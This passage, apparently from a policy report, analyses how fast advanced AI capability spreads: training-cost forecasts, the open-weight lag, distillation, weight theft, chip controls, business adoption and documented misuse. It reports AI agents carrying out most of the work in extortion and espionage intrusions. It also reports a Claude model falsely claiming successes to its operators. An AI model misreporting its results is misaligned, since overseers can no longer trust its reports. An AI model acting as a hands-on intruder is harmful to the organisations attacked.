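The method measures how much text a judge would have to read to tell an AI's writing from a human expert's. Choussat compares this to detecting a biased coin. Nine flips are enough to be fairly sure that a coin is biased if it lands heads 90 percent of the time, but it takes more than 16,000 if it lands heads 51 percent of the time. Similarly, a judge needs more text as the AI's writing gets closer to the expert's. Researchers can estimate how fast the difference shrinks by using a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's errors to its size and the amount of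 training data. Under this method, the AI counts as a scientist's equal once a judge could read a whole scientific paper without being able to tell which of them wrote it.

Several of the model's inputs are opinions. Epoch AI polled its own staff on how long the text should be, and got a range from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It also polled them on how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect one. The median answer was 53 times as much, with plausible answers from about 10 to 290, and Epoch AI calls this perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The scaling law comes from models trained on internet text, so it may not hold for scientific writing.

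The price of compute is less uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that a dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023, based on a $5,000 chip. Choussat assumes that the effective amount per dollar then triples every year. He starts with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and discounts it by a third, because progress in one area of AI does not always carry over to another. Epoch AI's model applies this discount to the exponent, which gives 3^(2/3), or about 2.1. Multiplying by 1.4 for hardware gives 2.9. Newer estimates of *a* suggest that tripling is too cautious.

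But 10^35 FLOP does not fit his dates. It would have cost $250 quadrillion at 2023 prices. If compute becomes three times cheaper every year, it would still cost about $13 trillion in 2032, more than a tenth of the world's economic output in 2023. In 2040 it would cost about $2 billion, hundreds of times more than single-digit millions.

The likely explanation is that 10^35 FLOP is an upper bound, as Choussat says in a note. Human scientists learn from far fewer examples than a language model, so better methods than imitating billions of texts presumably exist. Epoch AI allows for this by moving its estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run of 2023. It multiplies the gap from 10^25, measured in powers of ten, by 5/7, which reduces 10^35 to about 1.4 × 10^32. A training run of that size would cost about $18 billion in 2032 and just under $3 million in 2040, which matches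 the forecast. In Epoch AI's model, spending on the largest training run starts at about $60 million and grows by around 63 percent a year, so a run of this size would become affordable in 2033.

Choussat also expects progress to slow, with gains leveling off at about 250-fold for hardware and 10,000-fold for algorithms. If these were limits on all progress since 2023, the cost would never fall below about $140 million, and his startup could not have trained its model for $110 million. In Epoch AI's version, however, the hardware limit applies only to gains from specialized chip designs, which come on top of the general improvement in chips. The cost could therefore still fall to the single-digit millions, but the end of the forecast depends heavily on limits that nobody has measured.

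The compute requirement is the weakest input. If it is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the dates move by about six years at Choussat's rate of progress. Epoch AI used the whole range of possible requirements to forecast when AI would have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Its median was 2029, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 10 percent chance of after 2084 or never. Epoch AI says these results are not its considered view of when such AI will arrive.

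Requiring an AI to write a convincing paper could be too lenient a test, because the AI might not have done or understood the work the paper describes. It might report an experiment that would fail in a laboratory. The test could also be too strict, because a model might give dangerous advice long before its papers could pass for an expert's.

The interval between the forecast's two dates is more useful than the dates themselves. Choussat calls it the nonproliferation window, when only a few developers can afford a dangerous capability and governments can still decide what to do about it. He expects it to last from the early 2030s to about 2040. Costs take about eight years to drop from $18 billion to $3 million if they fall by a factor of 3 each year, but only about four if they fall by a factor of 8.4, the rate implied by newer estimates of algorithmic progress (a = 6). Those estimates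 therefore leave governments about half as much time as Choussat expects.

### The cost of running the model

A group that has trained or stolen a model still has to run it. This has become more important since developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Cottier observes in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that these models do better when their users spend more on running them. A small group might therefore get worse answers than a large company from the same model, because it has less money to run it.

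Cottier adds that a given level of performance quickly becomes cheaper to run. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared current and past prices for running models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that the price of a given score had fallen very fast. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for part of this decline. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, they looked only at open models and removed the effect of hardware prices, and found that prices still fell by a factor of about 3 a year. If that rate continues and chips also improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, a job that costs $1,000 to run today would cost about $13 in three years.

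This factor of 3 resembles the older estimate for training, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both alongside a guess of about 4 a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At these rates, the requirement halves every 7½, 8 and 6 months, respectively. The first two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues derived theirs from the price of using models and Epoch AI derived its own from the compute needed to train them. Either the price or the compute could fall without the other. For example, a developer can spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

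AI may also have become more capable only because users spend more on it. Zhu (2026), writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested this on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a human. Zhu looked for the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing on a budget of between 1/4 and 1/32 of what a human would cost. Progress was just as fast under these limits as without them. Models still fail most long tasks, though, and those they complete may be the cheap ones. Zhu replies that only the successes determine how long a task AI can handle, so only these need to be affordable.

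Running costs therefore do little to stop someone who needs a single piece of advice or one working program, and seriously constrain only someone who wants to run thousands of copies at once.

### Data and talent

According to the scaling law Epoch AI uses, a training run of 10^35 FLOP would need more than 10^18 tokens of text. That is equivalent to over a hundred trillion scientific papers of average length, while one large study of the scientific literature covered 120 million. Nobody could carry out the run as described, so an AI scientist would have to come from methods that learn more from less data, or from data that AI systems generate themselves.

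This makes the forecast less certain, but not necessarily too optimistic. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that better algorithms reduce the need for data as well as compute, but they warn that a few companies could come to hold most of the high-quality data. A rival could not then match their models at any price unless it obtained the data or the models themselves.

Talent is scarce too. Large training runs are difficult engineering projects, and a group that can pay for the chips may not be able to make them work together. Newcomers used to learn from publications. In 2019 OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2, but when it released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed almost none of this. New techniques now reach other developers mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. The estimates of a come largely from models built by well-staffed companies,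 so a criminal group's costs would probably fall more slowly than estimated.

Choussat concedes that secrecy and chip export controls delay the spread of AI, but he thinks the delay is temporary because others will eventually find the same solutions. So far, open-weight models have matched closed ones after a short lag, which supports his view.

### When being ahead protects people

Toner's point that a novice can misuse a fixed capability even when others are ahead does not apply in fields where winning depends on being better than an opponent. Pilz, Heim and Brown give financial trading and lawsuits as examples. A trading program that would have made a fortune five years ago may lose money against today's competitors.

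In cybersecurity, a company with the strongest model can find and fix flaws in its software before an attacker with a weaker model finds them. This protection fails if the company does not look for flaws, or if hospitals and small firms are slow to install the fixes. Neither condition depends on how much the attacker's model cost to train.

Biology may be different. Pilz, Heim and Brown observe that even an excellent model may not easily find a cure for a harmful biological agent developed with a weaker one. Some useful biology models are also small. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

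Choussat's forecast therefore supports only part of RAND's Wild Frontier scenario. It gives a reason to expect that many groups will be able to afford what only the leaders can afford now. But the scenario also depends on these groups gaining power relative to governments, and the performance effect works against that.

### The comparison with cryptography

Choussat prefers cryptography to nuclear weapons as a historical model for AI. The American government had a near-monopoly on cryptography for about thirty years after the Second World War. The machines it required were expensive. In 1943 the U.S. Navy paid $50,000 (about $1 million in today's money) for each of its codebreaking machines, and the general-purpose computers that came later cost millions.

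In the late 1970s university researchers developed strong new methods of encryption and published them, despite the government's objections. Choussat emphasizes that publication alone did not end the government's monopoly. Ordinary computers were too slow for RSA, one of the best-known of these methods, until the early 1990s, and the company that sold it almost went bankrupt in the meantime. Once personal computers were fast enough and the internet carried the software across borders, the controls collapsed, and by about 2000 the government had given up on them.

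Encryption closely resembles AI in several ways. Both are software that is expensive to design and almost free to copy. Both have great commercial value, which creates a lobby against restrictions, and supporters who favor open publication on principle. RSA also illustrates the access effect, since it took more than ten years of falling computer prices to turn a published idea into something anyone could use.

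However, an encryption method is a short piece of mathematics that a good programmer can reproduce from a paper, whereas someone who reads how to train an AI model would still need the chips and the data. Cryptography is therefore a better guide to what happens after someone publishes or steals a model's weights than to how quickly outsiders could train their own model.

Encryption also has a performance ceiling. Once a code is strong enough, even a government with a million times more computing power cannot break it, so a citizen with a cheap computer is fully protected. Most uses of AI have no such ceiling, because a rival with more chips can run a better model or more copies of the same one. Governments lost control of encryption when their greater resources stopped mattering, and that may not happen with AI.

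Choussat also notes that encryption mainly protects people, while AI can protect or harm them. The spread of encryption therefore turned out to be harmless on balance, but he thinks it would have been a disaster if cheap computers had made codes easier to break than to make. The history of cryptography thus supports his claim that controls on software weaken as computing gets cheaper, but not the claim that states suffer as a result. Governments adapted quite well to strong encryption, and in 2001 the United States made one of the new methods, AES, a federal standard.

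## Open-weight models as a test of how fast capability spreads

Choussat's forecast is about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, but researchers can measure how existing capabilities spread because several Chinese companies have published the weights of models that nearly match the best closed ones. These releases are also the closest real counterpart to one route in RAND's Wild Frontier vignette, in which a developer gives away a very powerful model.

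### What DeepSeek's R1 cost

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced this type of model with o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of benchmark scores, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's research digest *Open-weight models*, R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

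Many news reports said that DeepSeek had trained R1 for less than $6 million. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3, a model with 671 billion parameters (weights) that, according to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, came out in December 2024. The cost figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which puts the chip time for that model's final training at about $5.6 million. This excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, data and the extra training for R1.

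The figure is credible for the costs it covers. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would have cost about $8 million at the 2023 price in Epoch's Direct Approach model, and chips had become cheaper since. But a newcomer with $6 million could not have built R1, because it would not have known which training run to pay for.

V3 also fits the slower estimates of algorithmic progress. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, used less than a sixth of the compute and scores higher on Epoch AI's capability index, so the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year.

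A cheap model does not necessarily change much for its users. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think this changed in mid-2026 with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from its competitor Moonshot. They believe both can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic most of its money. If they are right, a year and a half passed between the alarm over R1 and the arrival of open models that could do much of this work.

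### How researchers measure the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI calculates the lag for a given day by taking the best open-weight model available and measuring the time since the leading model was last not significantly better. It then averages these daily lags over a longer period.

Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. An open model counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. Between January and late May 2026, the average lag by this generous standard was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score.

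Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The increase to four months is smaller than the difference between the two tests, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

Epoch AI lists two reasons the true gap may be larger. Closed developers do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more heavily for public ones. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the U.S. government's AI testing center, contains an example of the second problem. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87. On a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 61, and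 GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far an open model lags behind closed models on the day its developer publishes the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on November 4, 2026, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

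### The lag on hacking tasks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

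AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its result, and says the result cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. More recently, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) used a hacking-only version of Epoch AI's index and found a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3.

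| Estimate | Capability | Models or period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 by December |
| AISI | Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
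| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Almost all of these estimates are between two and ten months, but they do not form a trend. Different tests can give quite different results even for the same season. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer general lag from CAISI's April 2026 tests than Epoch AI found for that spring.

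An average can also hide a missing skill. In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building website interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested the model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned one into full control of the target, while the best closed models did so with about 20 on average. On a simulated company network, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small and poorly protected organizations.

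### How much warning a government gets

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. The time a government actually has also depends on when it learns of the danger:

preparation time = early access + open-weight lag − time to recognize the danger

Suppose officials test a closed model two months before its release and need one month to understand the results. If an open equivalent appears four months after the release, they have five months to prepare. If they have no early access and notice the problem three months after the release, they have one month to prepare.

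Some capabilities spread much faster than the average lag suggests, because open models improve in jumps. A capability that appears just before a jump spreads much faster than one that appeared just after the previous jump. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, matched GPT-4 after a lag of more than a year. But Raschka finds that closed models had reached Llama's own score only 71 days before Llama did. A government that expected a year to prepare would have had far less time for the newest capabilities.

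A few months is enough for some responses, such as fixing software flaws, but passing a law, training hospital staff or replacing old industrial equipment usually takes longer. Even a software fix can help an attacker, because it reveals where the flaw was. A report listed in Epoch AI's digest found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

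Leading developers also release new models every few months, so a government might still be preparing for one capability when the next appears. This somewhat supports RAND's picture of many disruptions at once, but only if each new model brings a danger that existing defenses do not cover.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Distillation may be part of the reason the measured lag is not longer. It requires only a leading model's answers to a very large number of questions, so followers can do it without the model's weights.

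The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, mainly by Chinese developers. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits its own changes to the model's design. American companies have an interest in blaming copying for their competitors' success, and outsiders cannot easily check either side's account.

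The delays of late 2026 are better evidence that companies benefit from distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to an anonymous source. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that these obstacles and the chip shortage could increase the lag to nine months. That is a journalist's projection, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had just been released with one of the shortest lags on record.

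Distillation alone does not make capability available to everyone, because the copier still has to train a model, and the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation are large. Criminals and radical groups could still benefit because Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba publish the weights of many of the resulting models.

### Theft of the weights

Someone could steal a model before its developer releases it, leaving a government no time to prepare, so the lag between closed models and comparable open-weight ones can't be used to predict how fast a stolen model would spread.

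The leak of Meta's first Llama model is a partial precedent. In March 2023, about a week after Meta had begun sharing the model's weights with selected researchers, somebody posted them online. No break-in was necessary, and Llama was well below the frontier, but Meta could not get the weights back.

Companies take the threat to current models seriously. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that the leading American laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against Chinese theft and distillation. But a theft leads to proliferation only if the weights spread beyond the thief. A foreign government that stole a frontier model would have good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it would give the same advantage to its rivals and domestic opponents. A criminal who wanted to sell copies would be more likely to start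 the kind of spread that RAND describes.

### Chips that escape export controls

In RAND's vignette, export controls fail and new manufacturers make advanced chips available to almost anyone. Only part of this has happened. Chinese companies have got around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

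A U.S. rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers of American chips to a foreign data center now need a license if the center offers customers from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. An insider quoted by The Business Times said that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all access to computing abroad, and that capacity within China could not make up the difference.

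By a rough calculation, the threshold can delay a company that wants to approach the frontier, but it still allows copying of models the size of DeepSeek's V3. An H100 performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40 percent of that maximum. At that rate, 750 H100s could repeat V3's training in a little over four months. They would need about seven years for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its compute is right.

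New manufacturers have not caught up either. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware. China could compensate by using more chips if it could make enough of them.

Export controls apply to countries and companies, so they mainly affect who can produce the next open model. They do little to stop a criminal group in Europe from renting a few servers to run a model that Moonshot has already published.

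### What else slows the spread

The strongest open models are very large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte per parameter, just holding the model in memory would take ten Rubin chips. Few people own such equipment, but renting it for a short job is cheap. AISI estimates that a long attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Ten thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460,000, so the expense matters mainly for large operations.

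Smaller models run on an ordinary computer but are weaker. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. In late 2026, however, Tom's Hardware reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B scored 20 on an index where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the best closed model scored 65. People mostly download the small models. TheCUBE Research, an analyst firm, counted about 55 times as many downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models as for Moonshot's. The models that reach the most people are therefore much weaker than the ones used to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones.

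The developers of closed models also hold back some of their strongest systems or offer them only with safeguards against misuse. Rivals cannot distill a model they cannot query, so restricting access may delay the open version. But if outsiders do not know that the model exists, they will underestimate the lag and how much time a government would have if the developer warned it early.

Open-weight developers have started to hold back models too. Z.ai postponed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay is short compared with a lag of several months. Once the weights are published, anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards. Because nobody can recall the copies, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing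 models in tiers according to their risk.

Alibaba went further and released its larger Qwen 4 model only as a service, without the weights. American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, as the Manhattan Institute points out. The frontier of open-weight models therefore depends on the business decisions of a few companies. In late 2025, CAISI saw more Chinese developers reaching that frontier, so the others could continue if one stopped. If all of them stopped, existing models would stay in circulation, but small groups would have to wait for better ones until they could afford to train them themselves.

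### The benefits of open release

Most users of open-weight models have ordinary reasons for choosing them. AISI says an organization can run such a model without sending its data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. AISI's own researchers use open weights for safety research they could not do on a closed model.

Openness also keeps prices low, because any company with servers can offer the same model, and competition pushes its price toward the cost of computing. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open models would most hurt firms that cannot afford models from the largest American laboratories. It cites an estimate that 80 percent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. Governments can also benefit, particularly those that cannot build a frontier model or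 do not want to send confidential records to a foreign company.

Defenders can use open models as well. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different organizations, since Hugging Face had engineers who could put a new model to work during an attack, and many hospitals and local governments do not.

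## What companies, criminals and radical groups have done with AI so far

Capable AI models now reach the public within months of the most advanced ones. In RAND's Wild Frontier scenario, the strain on governments comes from what companies, criminals and radical groups do with these models, rather than from access alone. All three groups have had general-purpose chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there is now some evidence on whether they behave as they do in the scenario.

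### How many companies use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. In July 2026, 21.7 percent reported using it, up from 17.7 percent in January, according to an analysis by the office-rental company WeWork in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. If the share kept growing by four percentage points every six months, half of American businesses would use AI by early 2030.

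Comparisons with earlier years exaggerate the growth in companies' use of AI. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis estimates that about 10 percent of companies used AI in late 2025 under the old question, double the share in mid-2024. In a chart that joins the two series, most of the sudden jump comes from the change of wording.

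The survey also counts every business equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weights the answers by employment, which raises the share using AI in the winter of 2025–26 from 18 to 32 percent. About a third of employees therefore work for a company that uses AI somewhere, although many of them may never use it themselves. The Minneapolis Fed describes business use as still largely experimental.

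Businesses have also become fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption. A Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, summarized by TechInformed, compares their expectations with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of businesses using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14 percent. In late 2025, over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports similar expectations, 20 to 23 percent, for the months up to May 2026.

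A government that follows the survey therefore gets about six months' notice of how many firms will adopt AI, unlike in the sudden rush that RAND describes. But the headline figure counts a firm that drafts emails with AI the same as one that has automated a whole department, so it would miss a wave of automation among firms that already use AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records are a more direct way to look for lost jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll company ADP's records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

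The 19 percent figure is a relative gap between two groups of young workers, not the share of jobs that disappeared. In their summary of the research, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that after November 2022, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

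The gap was 15 percent in the data up to July 2025. It has grown mainly because employers hire fewer young people, and less because they dismiss more of them. It appears mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers.

Economists at Google blamed interest rates rather than AI for the gap when the first version of the research came out in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when they control for exposure to interest rates and remote work, or leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Higher interest rates alone would not explain why the gap is concentrated among the young and in jobs that people automate.

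The researchers themselves raise more serious caveats. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. When they adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the estimates still point the same way but depend more on the choice of statistical method. The researchers call the patterns descriptive and do not claim to know how much of the gap AI has caused.

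According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That date weakens the case that AI is the cause, because ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of the year. Several prominent studies correlate employment in an occupation with its exposure to AI, according to a review by Brookings, a Washington think tank. Such a correlation does not show that the employers who stopped hiring were using AI.

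Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect so far would be a gradual decline in entry-level jobs. That could do lasting harm, since a firm that trains no beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff. But a government has time to respond to a gap that grows by four points a year, and job losses would have to be far larger to cause the damage to tax revenue and public trust that some theorists fear.

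### What criminals have done

The best-documented criminal cases come from AI developers, who can see how people use their models. In August 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which a criminal used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data and extort the owners. TechRadar's *Anthropic warns that its Claude AI is being 'weaponized' by hackers* reports at least 17 potential victims in one month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal automated nearly every stage of the attacks, including choosing which data to steal and using the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Foils AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree* reports that some demands reached half a million dollars.

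A year later, similar operations were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes several attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Others stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider, and got into airline systems holding records of tens of millions of passengers. Some of these break-ins took a few hours.

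People still chose the targets, reviewed what the AI had found and decided how to make money from it. Anthropic adds that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that humans directed every step in several of the most serious ones. AI has lowered the cost of each attack, but the typical victim is worth no more to attackers than before.

This can still change who gets attacked. For a criminal, an attack is worth attempting if

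chance of success × payment > cost of the attack

Suppose an attack costs $5,000 in labor and succeeds one time in ten. Only victims who would pay more than $50,000 are worth attacking. If AI cuts the cost to $500, that threshold falls to $5,000, and small clinics and schools become targets. These organizations are the least able to defend themselves, so more of the burden could fall on governments.

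Running costs matter less to criminals than to law-abiding groups, because criminals often use AI at someone else's expense. Several of the attackers that Anthropic investigated stole API keys, the credentials that let a company's software use a paid AI service. One stolen key powered further attacks for about three weeks. Another criminal tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model by attacking roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. With stolen keys, criminals can use closed models as well as open ones, though the developer can cut off access when it notices.

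Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the European police agency's assessment of online crime in 2025, identifies fraud as the fastest-growing area of organized crime. Fraudsters use AI to personalize their messages and write scripts for call centers. Voice bots screen large numbers of potential victims before a human operator takes over. Europol expects AI agents that plan and carry out crimes to raise the threat a great deal, but says their use is still developing.

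One of Europol's largest cases shows that criminals can operate on a large scale with ordinary equipment. Seven Latvians ran about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards and rented out the phone numbers. Their customers used the numbers to create more than 49 million online accounts. Police arrested the group in October 2025. Europol points out that such operations need a physical supply chain, which police can intercept.

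Europol also warns of a "velocity gap" between criminals and the police, which is some evidence of the strain that RAND predicts. But the police were behind before AI added to their work, and many of the difficulties Europol lists have little to do with AI. Investigators struggle with encrypted messages, short data retention periods and slow legal requests between countries.

Anthropic and Europol differ partly because they draw on different evidence. Anthropic selects the most notable and novel cases from its own service, while Europol relies on reports from police forces, and its assessment covers an earlier period. Neither can say how many of the attacks would have happened without AI, so the size of AI's contribution is unknown.

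### Government hackers use the same tools

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002 and attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state. The operators used Claude against about thirty organizations and broke into a few of them. Claude did most of the hands-on work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Claude sometimes reported false successes, so the operators had to check its results.

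A state-backed group ran the campaign, so it is not evidence for the part of RAND's scenario about nonstate groups. It is still a useful comparison, because the lone extortionist of August 2025 was already automating attacks in much the same way, and the two reached this stage within months of each other. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the approach in every class of attacker it investigated, and free software that anyone can download had helped it spread.

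Anthropic concludes that states and smaller groups now differ mainly in their intentions and no longer in their sophistication. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, summed this up as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. If that is right, one part of the Wild Frontier scenario has already happened.

However, a state can do more with stolen data than equally skilled criminals can. The same Anthropic report describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organizations, including Ukrainian government bodies and drone manufacturers. Its operators used AI to collect hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data and to keep their tools evading security software. A government can use stolen drone designs in a war. It can also employ analysts to study the data, and it has no reason to arrest its own hackers. AI has helped both states and criminals, and Anthropic's cases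 don't show that criminals have gained more.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Real cases rarely show how often attackers fail, but tests on a simulated network, known as a cyber range, do. In the British and American tests of July 2026, for example, Kimi K3 failed in nine of its ten attempts on a simulated company network.

A 10 percent success rate would be enough for a criminal willing to keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). Those attempts would cost $460 in total, based on AISI's estimate of $46 per attack for GLM-5.2.

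The calculation assumes that failure has no consequences, which is true on a range without active defenders. On a real network, a failed attempt can set off an alarm, and the defenders may block the attacker before the next one. The designers of a range also make sure it contains a way in, while a well-maintained network may have none that the model can find. The test ends once the model controls the network, but a criminal would still have to turn that control into money without getting caught.

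A cyber range can also make AI look less dangerous than it is, because it fixes the target in advance, while a criminal can scan thousands of organizations and attack the weakest. The ShinyHunters affiliates did this, often starting with passwords and keys that companies had left exposed.

### Radical groups: propaganda and planning

Violent radicals have used AI mostly for communication. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) reports that in 2025 they generated images, audio and video for propaganda and used chatbots to recruit and promote their ideas. Some also used AI for preliminary research on attacks.

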